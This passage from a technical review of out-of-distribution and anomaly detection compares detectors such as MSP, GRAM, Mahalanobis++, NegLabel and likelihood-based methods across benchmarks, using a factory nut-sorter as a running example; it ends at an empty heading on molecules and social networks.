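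The likely cause is that training recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits. ReAct's clipping depends on OOD images producing unusually large features, and a different recipe can remove that pattern. Augmentation methods affect the features in different ways, so this is consistent with the improvement with AugMix in OpenOOD. On ImageNet-200, a method related to MixUp raised the classifier's accuracy but lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 79.4%.

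An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the category of OOD images. Another 21% came from the interaction between model and detector, meaning that some detectors did well with some models and badly with others. The model alone and the detector alone each accounted for far less. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

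The results also show that MSP does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty, as in the example of the nut between two sizes. The table compares MSP with nearest neighbours and GRAM, which checks several layers of the network for unusual combinations of features.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctly classified ID images from OOD images | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
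| misclassified ID images from OOD images | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| correctly classified from misclassified ID images | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

MSP is the best of the three at catching the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so it often treats a difficult ID image as OOD. GRAM can't detect ordinary mistakes at all. MSP may therefore suit a system meant to decline whenever its answer might be wrong, but GRAM or nearest neighbours are better for finding new kinds of object.

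SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 models, but at 5.15 out of 21, other detectors often beat it. GRAM was second at 6.54, and the two confidence intervals overlap. This is surprising because GRAM scored well below MSP on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD 1.5. However, Krumpl and colleagues used GRAM code that follows the original method more closely, and they added the extreme and synthetic sets, so the variety of training recipes may not fully explain GRAM's better rank.

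They recommend the top methods from established benchmarks if the classifier had standard training. If it was strongly regularized, they suggest either methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, or a separate evaluation on that model.

### Other networks and degrees of shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the type of network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID data were four small or medium-sized image datasets. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data, as measured with CLIP. In each case they identified the group of leading scores whose differences were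 not statistically significant, rather than a single winner.

| OOD images | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Middle | class similarity, distance to decision boundaries, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far | class similarity, distance to decision boundaries, neighbour-guided energy | ViM and its residual |

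Class similarity here means the angle between an input's features and those typical of a class. Reconstruction error is the autoencoder score familiar from anomaly detection, applied here to the network's features. It led in one part of an OOD benchmark. Probability-based scores such as MSP were best at catching ordinary misclassifications on both networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the difference to a property called neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class lie close to their mean, and the means line up with the weights of the last layer. VGG-13 was much closer to this state than the transformer. Scores that compare an input with class means or class boundaries worked better when collapse was strong, while scores based on residuals worked better when it was weak.

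Another experiment used eight measurements of collapse to predict which scores would suit a new network, without using any OOD images for that network. The predictor learned from VGG-13 and then chose a shortlist of scores for each ResNet-18 model. Compared with any fixed choice of score, the best score on the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so the approach has so far worked only between closely related networks.

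The Mahalanobis score also depends heavily on the features. It reached only 55.4% on ImageNet's near-OOD sets in OpenOOD 1.5, barely above chance. A later version, Mahalanobis++, uses the same formula but first scales each feature vector to length 1. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that on ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of their comparisons, more often than any other, while the original was best in 6%.

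### Detectors that learn the dataset

If no fixed score always wins, one alternative is to train a detector on examples of OOD images. Lee and Kang tested how well such detectors work on new OOD datasets, using 11 ImageNet classifiers and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. They trained one version of each detector on half of an OOD dataset and another version on different OOD datasets, then tested both on the unused half of the first dataset.

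| What the detector learned from | ImageNet, same / new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same / new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No OOD images | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| 13 summaries of the distances to the classes | 92.1 / 90.2 | 85.2 / 80.4 |
| All the classifier's features | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |

A linear detector using all the features had a nearly perfect AUROC on ImageNet, but only about a quarter of its ten-point gain remained when it was tested on an OOD dataset not used in training. On CIFAR-100, the gain became a six-point loss. Testing on unseen images from a dataset used in training doesn't reveal this problem, because a detector that has only learned to recognise that dataset will still score well.

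Tuning a single constant on the validation images that OpenOOD 1.5 provides did not inflate the results on either benchmark. The usual practice of tuning on these images therefore seems safe for a detector with one setting, but not for one with many.

The score in the first row, VarRatio, needs no OOD images and has no settings:

S(x) = log min over c of d_c(x) − log Var over c of d_c(x).

VarRatio treats an input as suspicious if it is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. It beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. For the sorter, it scores the washer 1.7, the glove 0.3 and the nut between two sizes −3.5, which is the right order. But the extra-large nut scores −4.4 because it is much closer to "large" than to "small", so VarRatio accepts it, while plain Mahalanobis distance does not.

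### Results with larger classifiers

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, some much larger than ResNet-50. Its new OOD set contains 655 images that were in ImageNet-1K's validation set by mistake. Annotators checked that each image shows a recognisable object that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a different fish, a Denison barb. Over half of the images show something closely related to the class they were originally labelled as.

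The table gives the lowest FPR95 on several OOD sets for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers.

| OOD set | Lowest FPR95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

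NECO measures how much of an input's features lies along the main directions of the training features. Mahalanobis++ was best on seven of the 15 sets in the full comparison, more than any other detector, but lost on the other eight. These figures are optimistic because they show the best of 21 detectors for each set, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which detector that will be.

The FPR95 of 33.1% on SSB-hard is suspiciously low. If Bitterwolf and colleagues' estimate of the set's mislabelled images is right, even a perfect detector would score about 40%, so this detector rejects too many images that contain ID objects. One possible reason is that EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, from which SSB-hard takes its classes.

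No classifier came close to solving the task on the new set. The best combination, a linear classifier on DINOv3 features with a relative version of Mahalanobis++, still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. The best figure for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. Mahalanobis scores were best for six of the eight classifiers, but the margin was only two or three points where *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports it. With 655 images, the figures are uncertain by up to 3.9 points either way.

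### Detection from class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP need only the names of the ID classes to detect OOD images. Maximum concept matching (MCM) compares the image with each name and applies the softmax function:

p_c = e^(s_c/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s_j/τ),

where s_c is the cosine similarity between the image and name c, and τ is a temperature, here 0.01. The highest of these probabilities is the score, so MCM is MSP with names in place of trained classes.

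Suppose a user names three classes, "nut", "bolt" and "screw", and the model receives a photograph of a washer. Its similarities to the names are 0.26, 0.22 and 0.21. The highest probability is

e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²² + e²¹) = 0.98,

so MCM accepts the washer as a nut. The washer doesn't match "nut" especially well, but it matches the other two names worse.

NegLabel adds names of things outside the ID classes, called negative labels. Its score is the share of the total that falls on the ID names:

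s(x) = Σ_ID e^(s_c/τ) / (Σ_ID e^(s_c/τ) + Σ_neg e^(s_m/τ)).

If the negative labels include "washer", with a similarity of 0.29, the score falls from 1 to 0.05 and the system rejects the photograph. If they include only "glove" and "rag", each with a similarity of 0.15, the score stays close to 1.

In OpenOOD 1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP with MSP or maximum logit clearly beat an ImageNet classifier of the same size on far-OOD images, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports newer results for eight vision-language models, using different lists of negative labels and its own OOD set.

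| Negative labels | Mean FPR95 over eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores for each model) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the ID names | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 likely outlier categories from a language model | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each ID class from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the OOD objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

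The dictionary words helped least because NegLabel picks words unlike the ID names, while many test images show close relatives of ID classes. For two of the eight models, using these words was worse than using no negative labels. Asking a language model for relatives of each class works better because its answers are more likely to name the object in the image. With such a list, the best vision-language model accepted fewer OOD images than any supervised classifier, but the classifiers had no comparable information about what lies outside their classes.

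The method in the last row can't be used in practice because it requires the names of the OOD objects in advance. Its result shows that the models can already distinguish most of these images from the ID classes when given the right names. WinCLIP similarly uses descriptions of damage to detect defects, but a phrase such as "a damaged metal nut" can cover many different defects, whereas NegLabel needs a name close to each unfamiliar object. The factory could list washers, gloves and rags for its sorter, but the sorter could still mistake an unlisted object for a nut.

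## Experiments that separate rare inputs from out-of-distribution inputs

A benchmark score usually doesn't show whether a detector responds to rarity or to a different source, because most OOD test images are also unusual. Some experiments separate the two by using OOD inputs that a model rates as ordinary, or in-distribution inputs that a detector tends to reject.

### House numbers with a higher density than the training images

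By 2018, neural networks could estimate a density for whole photographs, so researchers could try Bishop's 1994 idea of flagging low-density images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it with Glow, a model that converts an image into numbers that follow a bell curve. The conversion is reversible, so the formula for a change of coordinates gives the density of the original image, which papers call the image's likelihood.

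The table shows the average surprisal in bits for each number in an image. Lower figures mean higher likelihoods.

| Glow trained on | New images from the same source | Images from another source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits. The typical house-number image therefore had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than the typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole set of house-number images was shifted toward higher likelihood, not just a few outliers, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. A model trained on house-number images, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

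Glow's likelihood combines the bell-curve density of the converted image with a factor for how much the conversion stretches the space. The density was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the stretching factor more than made up the difference. A version of Glow that stretched every image equally still gave house numbers higher likelihoods, so stretching was not the whole cause. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. The stuck sensor's readings get high densities for a similar reason, since they vary little and lie near the centre of the ordinary readings.

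### Complexity and background

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that simple images get high likelihoods regardless of their content. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. The likelihood of the noise rose steadily as they made it coarser, until each image was one colour.

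They measured complexity by L(x), the number of bits per value that a lossless image compressor needs, and subtracted it from the surprisal:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per value. Suppose a dog photograph has a surprisal of 3.5 and compresses to 5.0 bits, while a house number has 2.4 and 3.4. Their scores are −1.5 and −1.0, so the house number is now the more suspicious of the two. The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

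| OOD images | Surprisal alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction reverses the failures on simple images but helps much less with photographs of similar complexity that show other classes.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that image backgrounds can make likelihood misleading for this task. Handwritten digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothing, and the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with likelihood. They trained a second model on copies of the training images with some values changed at random, which destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the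 first's raised AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996 for distinguishing digits from clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

They also tested DNA, where OOD inputs arise more naturally, since a laboratory sample may contain an unknown bacterium. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and the OOD data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone had a weak AUROC of 0.626, whereas on the images it was below 0.5. The likelihood depended heavily on how many letters of a sequence were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria and can be similar in unrelated ones. The ratio raised AUROC to 0.755, a much smaller gain than on the image pairs.

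Both corrections are likelihood ratios that include a guess at the OOD distribution, p_out. The compressor represents images in general, and the second model represents data with the same background but no recognisable content. Their success shows that a better guess at p_out helps, but not whether the original model had estimated p_in correctly.

### Typicality or model error

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers might lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is almost zero, like the centre of a bell curve in many dimensions. Even a correct model of CIFAR-10 would then give them a high likelihood. Zhang and colleagues responded in 2021 that the models are wrong, because the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number and its true density there should be zero.

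Zhang and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how a model can be so wrong about house numbers and still produce good images. Suppose the true source produces a million ID images equally often, and 10,000 other images are OOD. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the ID images and 1% evenly over the OOD images. Each ID image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each OOD image has one in a million. The model therefore ranks every OOD image above every ID image, although 99% of the images it produces are ID. Its average surprisal on ID images is 13.8255, against 13.8155 for the true source (in natural-log units), so the error barely changes the usual measure of a model's quality.

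They also trained an image model with a penalty on the density it assigned to OOD images. Its likelihood on ID images stayed high. This kind of model can therefore represent a density that is high on ID images and low on OOD images, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion, that the failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model, because a test that generalizes typicality worked well on the usual pairs of datasets. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work because they correct the model's errors. If the model mistakenly gives an image a high likelihood, a typicality test flags the image because that likelihood is far from the average.

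The same result therefore fits both accounts. Deciding between them would require knowing the true density of CIFAR-10 at an image of a house number. Nobody can calculate that density, and Le Lan and Dinh showed that it depends on the coordinates used to represent the image.

Newer models still have the problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models detect OOD inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still cited the paradox as a reason for a new method.

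### Tables and learned features

Low density is a much better sign of an anomaly in ordinary tables of measurements than in images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a model from the same family as Glow on normal data from the 47 tables in ADBench. Its likelihood had the best mean AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.858, against 0.817 for the local outlier factor and 0.801 for isolation forest. They attribute the difference to the small number of measurements, below 100 in most of these tables, and to weaker correlations between measurements than between neighbouring pixels.

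Their claim that the failure is rare depends partly on how they define it. They count a failure only if most other methods do better and even the smallest of those leads is substantial. The yeast table had an AUROC below 0.5 but didn't count, because only seven of 13 other methods did better and one of them led by just 0.0002. It makes sense not to count a failure when the task is hard for every method, but under this rule a single narrow lead can also keep a real failure from being counted. The average AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the rule.

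What counts as an anomaly also differs between the tables and the image tests. The CIFAR-10 and house-number images were paired because they come from different sources, and the simpler source happened to get higher likelihoods. Neither experiment can measure how often a natural stream of photographs would contain unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training data.

Density-based detection for images can use features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) did this with a diffusion model in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* and matched the best existing detectors. They conclude that likelihood-based detection fails on images because of properties of pixel space, not because of likelihood itself.

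Li and colleagues found that using features doesn't always solve the problem. They modeled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then made the model steadily worse by gradually replacing the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction. The likelihood of ID images fell, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

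The size sorter shows why this result depends on the OOD images. With the measured spread, the washer has a squared distance of 100 because its missing thread is ten standard deviations from normal. With an equal spread of 1 in every direction, that distance falls to 1, less than the 2.25 of the sound nut between two sizes. The equal-spread model, which fits the ID data worse, would miss the washer. So a better fit to ID data can improve or worsen detection, and we can't tell which from ID data alone.

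Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with pixels. They scored images by the model's denoising error, which only approximates likelihood. Among models of celebrity faces, those with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but the best-fitting model was not the best detector. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed badly at detecting pictures of textures. When the researchers added noise to the texture pictures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

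Their clearest example of inputs that are rare but come from the same source as the training data needs no neural network. Suppose half of the training animals are dogs, split equally among 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, split equally among ten. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of the breeds rates every dog as more suspicious than every cat. A user looking for other species would want a model of the two species instead, and someone has to make that choice, as the factory did with its tint.

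### New classes with familiar features

Most OOD detectors use a classifier instead of a density model, and Li and colleagues mainly criticize these classifier-based detectors. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may never learn what distinguishes them from a new class.

In one test, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of new images of these classes correctly. Dogs were the OOD class. Dogs and cats had nearly the same features, because nothing in the training required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

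Li and colleagues picked these classes to produce a failure, so the tests show that it can happen but don't measure how often. Their larger comparison, which covers 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, comes closer to measuring the frequency. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. For the largest model, a vision transformer called ViT-G/14 trained on a vast collection of internet images, MSP still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD. Photographs of striped textures were particularly hard, and scores based on class outputs performed close to chance on them.

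They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's table gives 83% to 88%, although its text gives a figure above 92%. Accepting the SNLI pairs may do little harm, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and the model may well label these pairs correctly.

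### Ordinary photographs that look unfamiliar

The reverse error is to flag a natural in-distribution photograph as out-of-distribution. ImageNet-1K gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show objects from several of its classes. Li and colleagues used labels from human annotators to find them. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a screen, a classifier can reasonably divide its probability among the three classes, but the resulting MSP score suggests that the photograph is out-of-distribution.

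These photographs had clearly higher uncertainty than other ID images. When Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of scores based on class outputs was about 0.6, little better than chance. These images are common in the standard dataset and, unlike the dogs, were not selected to trick a network.

These inputs are also not rare in the sense of having low density. Photographs of a desk with a keyboard on it are common, for example. The detector reacts to ambiguity between labels, which can occur where the density of photographs is high. In the factory example, a nut halfway between medium and large is ambiguous in the same way.

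### How much error a better score could remove

Some errors occur because a score uses the features badly, and others because the features lack the necessary information. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained an oracle for each network, a linear classifier that learned to tell the features of ID images from those of OOD images. They tested it on held-out images from the same datasets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible because the oracle made it even after training on labeled ID and OOD images, which nobody has in practice.

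They then ran the Mahalanobis score twice, once with all the features and once with only the combinations that worked best for that OOD dataset. If the AUROC is 0.75 with all the features, 0.87 with the selected ones and 0.92 for the oracle, the score with all the features is 25 points short of a perfect AUROC. Of those points, 12 come from irrelevant features, 8 from features that don't separate the two groups and 5 from remaining faults in the score.

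On ImageNet-OOD, the irreducible error fell only slowly as networks grew and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14. For vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the reducible error.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the 5%, which is an estimate for linear scores on features from one late layer. Other scores might do better. A linear oracle can fail to separate inputs that a curved boundary would separate. If a network's only feature were the tint reading, a linear oracle's AUROC for the stuck sensor against good readings would be 0.5, while the likelihood ratio reaches 0.937 on the same feature. The oracle also uses only one layer, and detectors such as GRAM draw on several.

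The test also supports a more hopeful reading, because an error of 5 or 6 points suggests that the largest network's features contain most of the information needed to recognise ImageNet-OOD. Lee and Kang's linear detectors, which reached 98.9% on OOD datasets they had been trained on, also support this reading. But designers lack a way to find the useful features in advance.

### Remedies that leave the question unchanged

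Li and colleagues tried several common improvements. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two OOD datasets. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent.

Another remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little data to choose between models. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that represents a range of possible parameters. With more training images, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier. Epistemic uncertainty measures how much is left to learn about the known classes. It can be high for both a rare class and a new class, and plentiful data on the known classes can lower it for both.

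A classifier can also have an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Larger and more varied training data helped. Among 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, scored much higher on ImageNet-OOD. Part of the gain arose because these networks had already been trained on images of the supposedly new classes.

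### Rare training classes

The most direct way to test the effect of rarity is to make some training classes scarce. In a long-tailed dataset, a few common classes have most of the images and many rare ones have few. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 until the most common class, airplanes, had 100 times as many images as the rarest, trucks. They trained the same detectors on the full and reduced data and tested them on six OOD datasets.

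| Detector | AUROC, full / thinned | FPR95, full / thinned | Class accuracy, full / thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.9 / 72.3 | 52.5 / 66.1 | 93.5 / 72.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.7 / 89.9 | 14.6 / 34.8 | 92.8 / 73.3 |
| NTOM (outliers as an extra class) | 96.9 / 92.9 | 15.0 / 29.0 | 91.4 / 66.4 |

These figures pool all ten classes, but a plot of the network's features suggests which ones are hard to separate from OOD images. The OOD images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships but lay well apart from common ones such as airplanes and birds. When the network was trained on the full dataset, they lay well apart from every class. The overlap probably occurs because a network trained on few ships has low confidence in its predictions for them, as it does for objects absent from its training data.

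The thinned dataset is also much smaller, so some of the drop may come from having fewer images overall. Its rare classes are rare only in training. Horses, for example, are not inherently more unusual than airplanes, but a naturally rare class, such as an uncommon disease, may also be more varied or harder to label.

A pooled error rate can hide a high error rate on a rare class. Suppose 1% of the nuts on a belt are of a rare size, and the detector rejects all of them along with 4% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or about 5%. The detector would meet the usual target of accepting 95% of ID inputs even though it rejects every nut of the rare size. Anyone using an OOD detector on unbalanced data therefore needs the false alarm rate for each class.

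Standard corrections for unbalanced training did little for detection. Three of them, combined with outlier exposure, gave an FPR95 between 33.8% and 37.1%, compared with 34.8% for outlier exposure alone. Wang and colleagues' method pushes the features of rare classes, but not of common ones, away from auxiliary outliers. It raised accuracy from 73.3% to 77.1% and lowered FPR95 to 33.4%, still far above the 14.6% that outlier exposure reached with the full dataset.

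In later work, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds a second error. Detectors mistake rare-class images for OOD, and classifiers also assign OOD images to common classes. Changing the threshold can't fix both, because accepting more rare-class images also means accepting more OOD ones. The method selects auxiliary outliers that resemble rare classes, common classes or neither, and trains rare and common classes differently. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also requires good accuracy on the rare classes, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting them.

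Researchers still have to decide whether a rare class counts as in-distribution (ID). Wang and colleagues count rare classes as ID, and contrast their work with a medical study by Roy and colleagues, which treats all the common classes as ID and all the rare ones as out-of-distribution (OOD). Rejecting an image of a rare condition is therefore a false alarm in Wang and colleagues' set-up but a correct detection in Roy and colleagues'.

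### Rejecting answers that are likely to be wrong

Li and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure the wrong thing. Feature scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither measures the probability that the input comes from another distribution. The experiments support this description of the scores and show that the difference causes errors on natural photographs as well as contrived ones.

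Li and colleagues' advice is less helpful. They recommend methods that at least aim to estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but any such method must guess p_out or learn it from extra data, such as the unlabelled sample that Liu and colleagues use. An imperfect proxy that works on the expected inputs may be the best option available.

Many users also want something else. They want the system to decline when its answer would be wrong, whatever the reason. Let q be the probability that an input belongs to a new class, and m the probability that the classifier's answer is right if it doesn't. No answer is right for a new class, so the probability of an error is

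e = 1 − (1 − q) · m.

For a nut between two sizes, with q = 0.01 and m = 0.5, e is about 0.5. For an extra-large nut, with q = 0.9 and m = 1, e is 0.9. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining, the sorter should decline whenever e exceeds 0.1, so it should decline both nuts. An ideal OOD detector estimates only q and would accept the first nut. MSP is closer to an estimate of m and would accept the second.

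The two goals disagree on several of the inputs in these experiments.

| Input | A perfect OOD detector | A system that avoids errors |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with several ImageNet objects | accepts it | declines if one label is required and the choice is doubtful |
| Ship, when ships were rare in training | accepts it | declines if the classifier often gets ships wrong |
| Caption sentences with the usual three labels | rejects them | answers if the model is accurate on them |
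| Dog, for a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks | rejects it | declines |

In the first two rows, what Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count as false alarms may be useful warnings. Krumpl and colleagues' results fit this, since MSP was the best of their three detectors at catching the classifier's mistakes. The dog case is a failure by either standard, because the classifier's answer is wrong and the usual scores barely flag it.

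A classifier can reduce its errors by declining to classify inputs from rare classes, but this can make it less useful. For example, a clinic's classifier could keep its error rate low by declining every case of an uncommon disease, but a doctor may most need help with those cases. Declining is acceptable only if someone else then handles the case.

This alternative also can't be used for the factory's defect detector, which doesn't assign sizes and so gives no separate answer that could be wrong. Flagging the sound nut with a rare tint is therefore a mistake in itself.

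## What happens when methods are moved from one problem to the other

Researchers have taken detectors built for one of the two problems and run them on the other's benchmarks, using photographs, molecules and social networks. Some detectors work about as well in the new setting, while others do no better than chance or can't run at all.

### Anomaly detectors on OOD benchmarks

An anomaly detector can run on an OOD benchmark if its users ignore the class labels and treat all the ID images as one normal group. *OpenOOD* tested four anomaly detectors this way in 2022. Deep SVDD scores an image by its distance from a learned centre, and PatchCore scores it by its distance from stored normal patches. CutPaste trains on artificial anomalies, which it makes by cutting a patch out of a normal image and pasting it back in altered form. DRÆM reconstructs an image and uses a second network to compare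 the reconstruction with the original.

The table gives AUROC in percent. In the digits column, six handwritten digits are ID and the other four are OOD.

| Method | MVTec AD | Digits | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 90.8 | 55.8 | 56.4 / 58.9 | 53.5 / 49.1 |
| CutPaste | 91.2 | 46.5 | 80.3 / 83.2 | 71.7 / 83.3 |
| DRÆM | 97.0 | 57.7 | 77.3 / 83.3 | 72.7 / 85.4 |
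| PatchCore | 98.0 | unfinished | unfinished | unfinished |
| Nearest neighbours on classifier features | could not run | 97.5 | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 |
| MSP | could not run | 96.2 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 |

On CIFAR-10, DRÆM scored 13 points below nearest neighbours on near-OOD images and more than 9 points below on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100's far-OOD images, it scored three points above nearest neighbours, although G-ODIN and PixMix, which are not in the table, scored slightly higher than DRÆM. PatchCore had not finished any of the other benchmarks after 48 hours.

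DRÆM seems to respond mainly to surface appearance. When all ten digits were ID, it scored 99.1% on far-OOD images such as textures and places, compared with 96.7% for nearest neighbours. When the OOD images were also digits, it scored only 57.7%. A new digit has the same black background and kind of pen strokes as the known ones, so its surface looks mostly familiar.

With only one run per method, DRÆM's three-point lead on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. Deep SVDD's drop of more than 30 points is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10's ten classes may not fit around Deep SVDD's single centre. But Ruff and colleagues quote an AUROC of only 64.8% for Deep SVDD when a single CIFAR-10 class is normal, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

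The lack of class labels doesn't fully explain the anomaly detectors' low scores either. *OpenOOD* also ran CSI without labels. CSI trains a network to place altered copies of the same image close together and other images farther away. It scored 89.1% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, close to the nearest-neighbour method's score, but only 70.8% on CIFAR-100's. Unlabelled training can therefore produce features that work for ten broad classes, though in this test it did much worse with a hundred narrower ones. CSI is also hard to assign to one field. *OpenOOD* lists it as an OOD method, while *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one of the best anomaly detectors.

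These are 2022 results, and much stronger defect detectors have appeared since.

### OOD detectors without class labels

The classifier-based methods have no scores on MVTec AD because detectors there train on one product at a time, without class labels. MSP, for example, needs at least two classes. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors can be used for OOD detection but not the other way round.

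This is true of scores computed from class outputs, but adding labels would not necessarily make such scores useful for finding defects. The factory's size sorter has three labels, so MSP can run on it. The sorter will probably still give one size a high probability when a nut is scratched, so MSP will accept the nut, which is correct for sorting by size but misses the defect.

Class names can sometimes replace labelled training images. Earlier researchers used CLIP for OOD detection by giving it the names of the ID and OOD classes. Liznerski and colleagues adapted this to anomaly detection with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". As in WinCLIP, they convert the image's similarity to each description into a probability, and the anomaly score is the probability of the second description. A dog photograph with a similarity of 0.20 to the first description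 and 0.23 to the second scores 0.95.

This method set a new best result on the one-class tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any training images. But CLIP's own training data very probably included dogs, so the dog was not new to it. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, but point out that average performance on other tasks hardly changed when CLIP's developers removed overlapping images from its training data.

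### Molecules and social networks

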